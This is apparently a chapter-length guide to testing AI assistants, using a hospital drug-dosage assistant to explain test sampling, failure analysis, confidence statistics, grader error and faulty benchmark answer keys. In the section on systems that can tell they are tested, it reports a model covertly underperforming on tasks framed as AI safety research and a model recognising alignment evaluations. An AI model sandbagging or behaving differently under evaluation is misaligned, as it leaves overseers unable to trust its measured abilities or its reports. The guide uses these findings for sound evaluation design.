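An organisation should draw its test tasks from records of what people ask, because guesses can be far off. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Someone guessing what to include in an election test might well have put that request at the top of the list.

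Before launch, the hospital has no log of conversations with its assistant, but the pharmacy has years of phone notes and messages from nurses. These would show how often nurses ask about a standard dose, a maximum daily dose, an adjustment for weak kidneys or a missed dose. They would also show how nurses phrase their questions, including the abbreviations they use.

Borrowed questions are a weaker substitute. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting, using prompts taken word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. This is much better than inventing prompts, but people may write to a chatbot in longer sentences and with more personal detail than they type into a search box. The test would miss any errors that depend on those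 differences.

Once the hospital has defined failure, testers also need to grade how serious each failure is. About 14% of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Innovating for the Public Good separately counted the 5.9% that could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step, a figure that would matter more to an election official.

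For the dosage assistant, it may be enough to add a middle grade to the two in the earlier risk calculation.

| Severity | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | The assistant refers a routine question to a pharmacist and the nurse loses a minute |
| Moderate | 10 | The interval between doses is wrong and the patient needs extra monitoring |
| Severe | 100 | The dose is ten times too high |

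Fixing the grades in advance keeps the pharmacists from calling an awkward result minor.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out in advance how a system could fail. For each possible failure, they list the likely causes and effects, the signal that would reveal it and the control that would prevent or limit it. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI and include human and organisational causes, such as automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it) and an unclear route for passing a problem to someone else.

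Four rows for the dosage assistant might look like this:

| Failure mode | Likely cause | Detection signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives an outdated dose as current | An old drug list is still among its documents | The log shows an old list version; wrong answers to a fixed set of questions about recently changed drugs | Delete old lists; rerun the fixed set after every revision |
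| The assistant invents a dose for a drug that is not on the list | The search finds nothing and the model answers from its training text | The answer cites no entry on the list | Block any dose without a list entry and refer the nurse to a pharmacist |
| The assistant leaves out the kidney warning | The nurse did not mention kidney function and the assistant did not ask | The answer concerns a drug that the kidneys clear but says nothing about them | Make the assistant ask before it gives a dose |
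| A nurse acts on a wrong answer | Automation bias; no obvious pharmacist to call | In a rehearsal, nurses accept wrong answers that pharmacists planted | Show the list entry beside the answer, with a pharmacist's number |

An organisation needs such a table even if its model is connected to good documents. *Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management*, a systematic review, discusses Aeyeconsult, a medical assistant that retrieves documents before it answers. Aeyeconsult was more reliable than a general-purpose chatbot, but it still sometimes gave no answer, multiple answers or contradictory answers. The review traces such faults to the model, the search or the step that combines several sources. The table separates causes from failures because a hospital that knew only that an answer was wrong could not tell which of these to repair.

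The hospital can rank the rows by adding a term to the risk formula for whether anyone notices the failure in time:

harm per 1,000 questions = failures per 1,000 × share that nobody notices × severity points

Suppose the pharmacists expect 2 outdated doses per 1,000 questions and think nurses would miss 90% of them, because the answer looks normal and cites a real list. If each missed error counts for 100 points, the harm is 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 180 points. Suppose they also expect 4 invented doses per 1,000 questions, but think nurses would miss only 25% of those, because the ward does not stock the drug and someone would have to ring the pharmacy. The harm from invented doses is then 4 × 0.25 × 100 = 100 points. Outdated doses therefore rank above invented ones, although they are half as frequent.

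These inputs are guesses until measurements from tests replace them. They are good enough to decide where to test hardest, but not whether to launch.

### Building the test set

Pan and colleagues advise testers to begin with representative conditions and then probe the boundaries, where failures become more likely or more severe. A random sample of past questions covers representative conditions well but includes few boundary cases. If 1 question in 200 concerns a drug whose dose has just changed, a random sample of 500 will contain two or three such questions on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.995^500, or about 8%.

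The remedy is to stratify the questions by dividing them into kinds and choosing how many of each to include according to risk as well as frequency. The pharmacists may have to write some of the rare questions themselves. The results below are invented.

| Kind of question | Share of real questions | Questions in the test | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine dose | 90% | 200 | 196 (98%) |
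| Ambiguous, or missing a detail | 7.5% | 100 | 85 (85%) |
| Unanswerable from the list | 2% | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Recently changed dose | 0.5% | 100 | 80 (80%) |

An ambiguous question might give a drug name that two products share, or leave out the patient's kidney function, and the model should ask for clarification. An unanswerable question might concern a child, chemotherapy or a drug that is not on the list, and the model should decline and refer the nurse to a pharmacist. Both kinds are worth including because a model may answer anyway, as the four models in the previous section did when they calculated solutions to impossible mathematics problems.

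The assistant handled 451 of the 500 questions correctly, or 90.2%. That figure is misleading, because the test contains far more hard questions than the wards do. Weighting each row by its share of real questions gives

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.075 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.005 × 0.80 = 0.968

or 96.8%, which is the better estimate of everyday accuracy. But the weighted figure nearly erases the last row. Out of 1,000 real questions, the assistant would get about 18 routine ones and 1 recently changed dose wrong. If the 18 are minor and the 1 is severe, the single error does more than five times as much harm as all the others together. The hospital should therefore report every row, bearing in mind that 100 questions give only a rough estimate of each.

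The strata that matter depend on the setting. An election test needs questions from many places, because voting rules often vary even between counties, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out. It may also need questions in several languages. In the test by Innovating for the Public Good, voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

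A large test can contain very few of the cases that matter most. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the study's data. Only four of the study's 60 basic patient descriptions were unambiguous emergencies. Each had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, so the 51.6% represents 33 failures out of 64. A hospital would learn much more from testing 16 different emergencies than from testing 16 versions of one asthma attack.

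### The form of the questions and answers

The same study required the model to choose a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how patients use a chatbot. To test how much this mattered, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats, with identical medical content. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care when it had to pick a letter, but did so all 25 times when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care all 25 times in both formats.

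Multiple-choice tests do not always underrate AI systems. In a second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the original 60 descriptions as messages from patients and gave them to six models. The models' free answers were within the accepted range 78.7% of the time, slightly below the 81.8% for the original format. On the four emergencies, markers counted 50% of the free answers as under-triage, compared with 17% in the original format.

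All of those free answers had recommended same-day care, but the scale offered "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and the markers chose the first. Also, 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient should check first, which a one-message test cannot score. Part of the apparent failure therefore came from the scale.

The test for the dosage assistant should use the format nurses will see, and the pharmacists should decide in advance how to score conditional advice. "Give 500 mg, but call the pharmacist first if kidney function is low" is a good answer if the nurse can look up the kidney result, but less good at night on a ward where no result is available.

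Rewriting a question can change its meaning. An AI model was told to add and remove nothing when it rewrote the 60 messages, but a doctor who compared them with the originals found that 8 had changed in content or urgency and needed replacing. If the hospital uses a model to produce extra test questions, a pharmacist should read each one.

### Testing the configuration that people will use

An AI model's score can depend heavily on the filters and settings around it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by independent organisations of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer versions. Anthropic's filters screened each request for topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests. Customers using the API, Anthropic's interface for developers, got a refusal instead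 unless they had switched on the same fallback.

The testing firm Vals AI scored the model in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback on, the model got 93.18% and came second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the model got 55.56% and came 94th. Both scores are accurate, but they describe different products. The firm's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a buyer who looked only at that index would have missed the much larger drop on GPQA Diamond.

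A hospital that had built its assistant on the API without the fallback would have seen results closer to the second figure on any questions the filters flagged, which might include a nurse's question about a toxic dose. With the fallback on, some answers would have come from the weaker model, and in Anthropic's coding tool only a separate log entry recorded the switch. The hospital should therefore log which model produced each answer.

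The voting test led to a dispute about the same issue. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude's rate was the worst that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good singled out. In a reply reported by NPR in November 2026, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

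The objection is sound in principle because voters use the app, and results from the developer interface alone would not show what they see. But if the web results were comparable, the safeguards missing from the developer interface explain little of the error rate. If the hospital's assistant runs through a developer interface, by contrast, a trial in the consumer app would be misleading.

Products also change during a test. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI search replaced written summaries with lists of links partway through its study, around 2 February 2026, more so for elections than for some other topics. In October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now had access to official voting information from the organisation Democracy Works. A test of the underlying model alone would probably have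 missed that improvement.

The hospital should therefore record the model version, the instructions, the drug list, the filters, the interface and the date of every run. It can also ask the model the same 20 questions at the start and end of the test period. A clear shift in the answers would suggest that the supplier had changed something in between.

Sending questions to a supplier can spoil a test. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation to avoid exposing its private questions. The hospital has to send its questions to the assistant, but it can find out how long the supplier keeps them, remove patients' details and write new questions for later rounds.

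### Putting people in the test

A system that does well on its own may do badly when people use it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a language model, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

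On their own, the language models identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of the scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that these people chose the right course of action less than 44% of the time, no better than the control group.

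Bean and colleagues found three causes. Participants often did not know what information the model needed. Small differences in how they asked produced very different answers. The models also mixed good advice with bad, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, links the result to a wider weakness of benchmarks: "many evaluations fail to measure what they claim to measure".

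Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* lists the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer models may be better at getting users to supply details they have left out. The participants were also responding to written scenarios, not their own symptoms. So the size of the gap may not be the same for a current system, especially one used by nurses.

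But the first cause, missing information, doesn't depend only on the model's medical knowledge. Doctors fill the gaps by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. A benchmark that supplies a complete, orderly description doesn't test whether the model can gather that information itself. The paper therefore proposes evaluating behaviour early in a consultation, such as whether the model asks the key questions first and whether it corrects an unsafe plan.

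Nurses know far more than the public about which details matter, but a busy nurse can still forget to mention a kidney result. The hospital can measure this by giving nurses patient cases instead of ready-made questions. It would randomly assign half the nurses to use the assistant and half to use the drug list as they do now, and mark the dose each nurse writes down. The control group is essential because even if nurses with the assistant get 94% of doses right, they are doing worse than the others if the others get 97%.

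The hospital should also test the assistant alone on the same cases, with every detail filled in. If the assistant gets 98% right alone and nurses using it get 94%, most of the errors come from the exchange between nurse and assistant. Buying a better model might then help less than making the assistant ask about kidney function.

### When the system can tell that it is a test

Some recent models behave differently depending on how a task is described. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the instructions presented the work as AI safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as research into making AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

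Models may also recognise a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Neither result concerns drug doses, and a dosage question gives a model much less reason to behave differently under test than a scenario about safety research does. Even so, the hospital can easily make its test realistic. It can copy nurses' real messages, including typing errors, send them through the ordinary interface from ordinary accounts, and keep words like "test" and "evaluation" out of the instructions and file names. After launch, pharmacists can mark a sample of live answers in the same strata. If routine questions score 98% in the test and 92% on the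 wards, the test failed to reflect something about how nurses use the assistant, whether or not the model recognised it as a test.

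## How much can a test result prove?

If pharmacists mark 300 of the dosage assistant's answers and find no errors, the hospital cannot conclude that the assistant never makes mistakes. Dobriban points out in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) that generative models come with no guarantee of correctness by default. A test can only support a claim such as "the failure rate is below 1%", at a stated level of confidence. The strength of the claim depends on how many cases the testers used, how they chose them and how accurately they marked the answers.

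### How many clean cases a claim needs

Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of real questions. The chance that it gets one randomly chosen question right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, and they call this 95% confidence. The number of cases they need comes from solving

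(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a system passes n test cases without a failure, the result supports a failure rate below about 3/n. Supporting a rate ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many cases.

Testers need more cases if any of them fail. To claim a failure rate below 1%, they need 473 cases if one fails and 628 if two do. In the invented test in the previous section, the assistant got 196 of 200 routine questions right. That is an observed failure rate of 2%, but the result rules out only rates above about 4.5%. On recently changed doses, the assistant got 80 of 100 right, and its true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

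In this test, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. Good systems can also fail the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% answers all 299 questions correctly only about 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so about 74% of the time. A hospital that does not want to reject good assistants needs a larger test that allows a few failures.

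Retesting weakens the claim. Goodhart's law already rules out reusing the same 299 questions after the supplier has fixed an error. Even with new questions, each attempt gives a poor assistant another chance to pass. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single test and about a 22% chance of passing at least one out of five.

### Clusters and gaps in the sample

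The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the testers drew them at random from real use. Test sets often break the first assumption because several questions resemble each other. Suppose the hospital writes 300 questions by taking 30 drugs and asking about each in ten different wordings. If the assistant has the right dose for a drug, it will probably answer most of the ten correctly, so the tenth wording adds little information. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases that the test is worth is

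effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 questions provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones, and a run with no failures supports a failure rate below 5.3% instead of below 1%. With ρ at 1, they provide as much evidence as 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. Repeating identical questions brings ρ close to 1, as NinjaHawk's test of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests.

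A sample with gaps is worse, because no formula can correct for the missing questions. If all 299 questions concern routine doses, a run with no failures supports a failure rate below 1% on routine doses, which make up 90% of what nurses ask. The assistant could fail on all of the remaining 10%, making its overall failure rate at least 10%, and the test would not detect it.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

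A few thousand test cases may be enough for most uses of an assistant, but systems that can kill people often need much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such software runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see one, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years. Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

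Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took a real program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and extended the trend. They estimated that the program would be good enough only after engineers had removed 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Proving that shared errors are rare enough takes as much testing as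 proving the reliability of a single program.

One AI model is less useful as a check on another if both tend to make the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. Suppose two models each get 2% of dosage questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04% of questions. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 1%, 25 times as many.

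Driving is a less extreme case. Kalra and Paddock (2016) studied the safety testing of self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the same calculation as for the dosage assistant, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

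Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

A larger fleet can cover the distance much faster. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. When RAND published its report, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to GlobalSpec. By June 2026 Waymo had passed 270 million driverless miles, Fortune reported that November. But a company reaches such distances by putting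 the cars into service, so the public shares the risk while the company gathers the evidence.

The time needed to mark answers usually limits how much reliability a hospital can demonstrate. If nurses ask 200 questions a day, 29,956 cases are five months of questions. At three minutes per answer, pharmacists would spend about 1,500 hours marking them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, judged that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". For language models, the time experts need for marking lowers those levels further.

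### Getting more evidence from fewer cases

Stratifying the test, as in the previous section, also lets a small number of questions support a stronger claim. In the invented figures, recently changed doses account for 0.5% of real questions. If the assistant answers 299 of these without an error, its failure rate on them is below 1%. It then gets changed doses wrong in fewer than 0.5% × 1% = 0.005% of all questions, or 1 in 20,000. A random sample would need almost 60,000 questions to include that many about changed doses.

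Severity can determine how to divide up the test. For a fixed total, testers get the most precise estimate of average harm if they give each kind of question a share of the test proportional to

w × s × √(p(1 − p))

where w is its share of real use, s is the severity of a failure in points and p is the expected failure rate. Suppose an error on a routine dose costs 1 point and an error on a changed dose costs 100. Routine doses then score 0.9 × 1 × 0.14 = 0.126, and changed doses score 0.005 × 100 × 0.4 = 0.2. Of 300 questions on these two kinds, 184 should concern changed doses. The hospital has to guess the failure rates at first, but it can use measured ones in the next round.

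Accelerated testing exposes a system to more use or harsher conditions than it would normally meet. Pan and colleagues describe three forms: running more tasks in less time, feeding the system difficult or corrupted inputs, and making its surroundings fail, for example by cutting off a tool. Running more tasks helps only if testers can check the answers fast enough, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than running the program.

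Difficult inputs and broken tools are better for checking safeguards than for estimating everyday failure rates. The hospital could remove a drug from the list, ask the assistant about it and see whether it refuses to give a dose. If it refuses in 299 such trials with different drugs, the hospital has good evidence that the safeguard works. But the hospital can't convert that result into a failure rate on the wards without knowing how often entries go missing in practice.

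Evidence about a system's design can support claims that would take too many test cases to establish by testing alone. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler call for mathematical proof that life-critical software meets its specification, which they say is feasible only if engineers design the system for it and keep the number of interacting parts low. Nobody can produce such a proof for a large language model. But the hospital can place a short conventional program after the model to block any dose above the maximum on the drug list. If the list has 800 drugs, testers can check the program on all 800. A tenfold overdose could then reach a nurse only if the program or the list was wrong. Testers would still need to check for doses that are below the maximum but wrong for a patient with kidney disease, because the program would not catch them.

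### Separating hard questions from weak systems

A test score can describe accuracy on the questions in the test or on all the similar questions people might ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The hospital needs generalized accuracy, because nurses will ask questions that were not in the test.

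Generalized accuracy is harder to pin down. The assistant may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next, which makes both kinds of accuracy uncertain. The test may also happen to contain easier or harder questions than usual, and this matters only for generalized accuracy. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of an average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

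B/n + W/(nK)

where B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the B/n term drops out. The table shows the 95% margins of error for an invented assistant with an accuracy of 80%, taking B as 0.12 and W as 0.04.

| Test design | Margin for the questions in the test | Margin for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one run each | ±3.9 points | ±7.8 points |
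| 100 questions, five runs each | ±1.8 points | ±7.0 points |
| 500 questions, one run each | ±1.8 points | ±3.5 points |

Writing more questions narrows the margin of error for new questions. Repeating the same questions barely narrows it, though it does measure how consistent the assistant is. The difference between test questions and new ones also affects comparisons between products. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A supplier can therefore be right that its model beat a rival on a benchmark, even if that result gives little reason to expect the same on other questions.

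Average scores also mix the ability of a system with the difficulty of its questions. Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the two separately from the results of many systems on many questions. In its simplest form, the model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

where P is the chance that a particular system gets a particular question right. The model treats the questions as random draws from a larger population of questions, which is what allows it to estimate generalized accuracy.

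Suppose assistant A has an ability of 2 and takes a test in which every question has a difficulty of 0. Its expected score is 88%. Assistant B has an ability of 3 but takes a test in which every question has a difficulty of 2, so its expected score is 73%. A buyer who compared the averages would choose A, although B's expected score on A's test is 95%. To discover this, the analyst needs a link between the tests, such as questions that both assistants answered.

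*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) warns that the same confusion arises when testers save money by using only part of a benchmark. The study uses item response theory, a related method from educational testing. Measuring each question's difficulty is expensive, so the study trains a model to predict it from the question's text.

Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Pharmacists may be no better at guessing which questions will be hard for an assistant, which is another reason to test the ones that seem easy.

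Two tasks can have the same average score but different patterns of errors. In a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models scored about 83% both on solving word problems about small tables and on judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions, so an organisation could more easily identify the problems a model gets wrong and send them to a person.

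Mixed models require more assumptions than a simple average, although analysts can check some of them against the data. If a hospital is testing one assistant on independent questions, an average with the correct margin of error is probably enough. A mixed model is more useful for comparing several assistants. It is also more useful when many questions concern the same drug, because the analyst can account for this clustering by adding a term for each drug.

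### Trends in live data

After launch, the evidence is often a monthly count of failures. Suppose nurses ask 4,000 questions in January and get 12 wrong answers, then ask 2,500 in February and get 9. The number of errors has fallen by a quarter, but the error rate has risen from 3.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 questions.

Pan and colleagues' analysis of self-driving cars in California uses miles in the same way. For each company, they modelled the number of disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) as

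expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate and β the monthly trend, so a negative β means disengagements per mile are falling. Waymo's β was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month. Its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.011. The estimate was 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the 1.96 that analysts usually require.

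That calculation assumes that monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Real counts often vary more because bad months cluster or a company changes its cars or routes. Pan and colleagues measured the extra variation with a ratio φ, which is about 1 when the Poisson assumption holds. Waymo's φ was 2.03, so its counts had about twice the expected variance. They multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which raised it to 0.016 and left the estimate only 1.3 standard errors below zero. The ranges below use their corrected standard errors.

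| Company | φ | Estimated monthly change in disengagements per mile | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved by this measure even after the correction. Waymo's trend is indistinguishable from zero, but Waymo may still have improved. It already had the lowest rate of the four, and its data are compatible with a steady fall of up to 5% a month. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right response is to keep monitoring rather than report progress. Their correction widens the margins but does not explain the extra variation, and combining all of a company's cars hides differences between them.

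A hospital that counts its AI assistant's errors each month faces the same problem. If one faulty update to the drug list causes eight of February's nine errors, those eight are closer to one failure than to eight independent ones.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All the calculations so far assume that someone marks every answer correctly. Because expert marking is slow, many organisations use an automated grader, a model or program that scores another system's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge how severe their agents' errors were, and they list this as a limitation.

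If the grader's error rates are known, the hospital can correct for them. Let Se be the share of real failures that the grader catches and Sp the share of good answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is r, the grader reports

observed rate = r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp)

The first part is the real failures it catches, and the second is the good answers it wrongly fails. Solving for r gives

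r = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the grader has an Se of 0.80 and an Sp of 0.95, and it fails 8% of the assistant's answers. The true failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%, half the reported rate. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 answers.

| | Grader fails it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 32 | 8 | 40 |
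| Answer is right | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Good answers far outnumber bad ones, so a grader that wrongly fails even a small share of the good ones can produce more false alarms than real failures. Here, 48 of the 80 answers that the grader failed were right. It also passed 8 wrong answers. The correction counts these but cannot identify them, so a corrected average is little help if any of them is a tenfold overdose.

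The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of Se and Sp. If pharmacists check 200 good answers and the grader passes 190, Sp is 0.95 with a margin of about 3 percentage points. If Sp were actually 0.92, the corrected failure rate would be zero, and if it were 0.98, the rate would be 7.7%. Checking 2,000 good answers would narrow the range to between 2.8% and 5.2%, assuming Se is known exactly. Se is harder to measure because failures are rare, and a random sample of 200 answers would contain only about eight failures. The pharmacists can add wrong answers they have written, but invented errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

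Graders can also treat systems differently. Queen and Zou found that models tend to favour their own answers, so a hospital comparing two assistants should measure Se and Sp separately for each, particularly if one uses the same model as the grader.

*SALUS* (2026) applies a similar correction to finding faulty questions in a benchmark. An automated checker flags suspicious questions, and people review a random sample of 200. The review gives the checker's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and its recall (the same as Se). The fault rate across the whole benchmark is the flag rate × precision / recall. For the dosage grader, this again gives 0.08 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 4%. The formula works only if the reviewed sample resembles the rest of the data, because precision changes with the failure rate.

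How often a grader agrees with experts is a poor guide to its quality. The grader in the table agrees with the pharmacists on 94.4% of the 1,000 answers, but a useless grader that passed every answer would agree on 96%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.51 for the first grader and 0 for the useless one. Anyone buying a grader should still ask for Se and Sp, which show how often it makes each kind of mistake. Experts also disagree with each other, so two pharmacists should independently mark some of the same answers before the hospital treats either one's marks as the truth.

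### When the answer key is wrong

Even a perfect grader produces wrong scores if the answer key contains errors. If 2% of the key is wrong, a flawless assistant will appear to fail about 6 of 299 questions. The hospital could not then show a failure rate below 1%, however many questions it added.

Faulty answer keys are common in published tests. τ-bench is a widely used benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every task in its airline and retail sections. In one airline task, company policy allowed compensation for a delay only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the key required the agent to pay $150, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed.

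Rabanser and colleagues reported errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and used only the other 26. A page on Princeton's evaluation site, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists incorrect keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions among the faults. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that such faults capped scores at about 70% in the airline section and 92% in retail. They also found many instructions too vague. In one, a customer with two credit cards asked to pay with "the credit card".

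After the corrections, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking's from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 moved from last of the three to first. Some of the rise may be due to easier tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues also added missing details to the instructions. But a company that chose its customer-service agent by the original scores could well have picked the wrong one.

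Wrong answer keys distort measures other than accuracy. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the clean set, the agents' confidence matched their results much better on the clean tasks. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Two audits of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, found errors in many of its tasks. *SALUS* reports errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks, or 34%. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected 48 of 100 tasks. Chance would not easily explain a gap this large, so the auditors probably applied different standards. The second audit also altered the data behind six tasks because some incorrect queries had been producing the right result, which makes a system look better than it is.

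An audit that starts from a system's apparent failures will miss faults of that kind. The corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test on long documents, came from questions that one system had answered confidently but got no marks for. This method finds errors in an answer key efficiently but, as the paper acknowledges, leaves the overall error rate unknown. It can also bias a score upwards. If pharmacists recheck only the answers marked wrong, their corrections can raise the assistant's score but never lower it. They should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

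An incomplete answer key can distort a test result as much as a wrong one. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked whether the statute articles they cited appeared in a database built from court decisions. When an early version of the database held about 467,000 citation records, between 15% and 21% of the models' citations appeared to be invented. Ten weeks later, the database had grown to 331 million records, and the apparent hallucination rate for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%.

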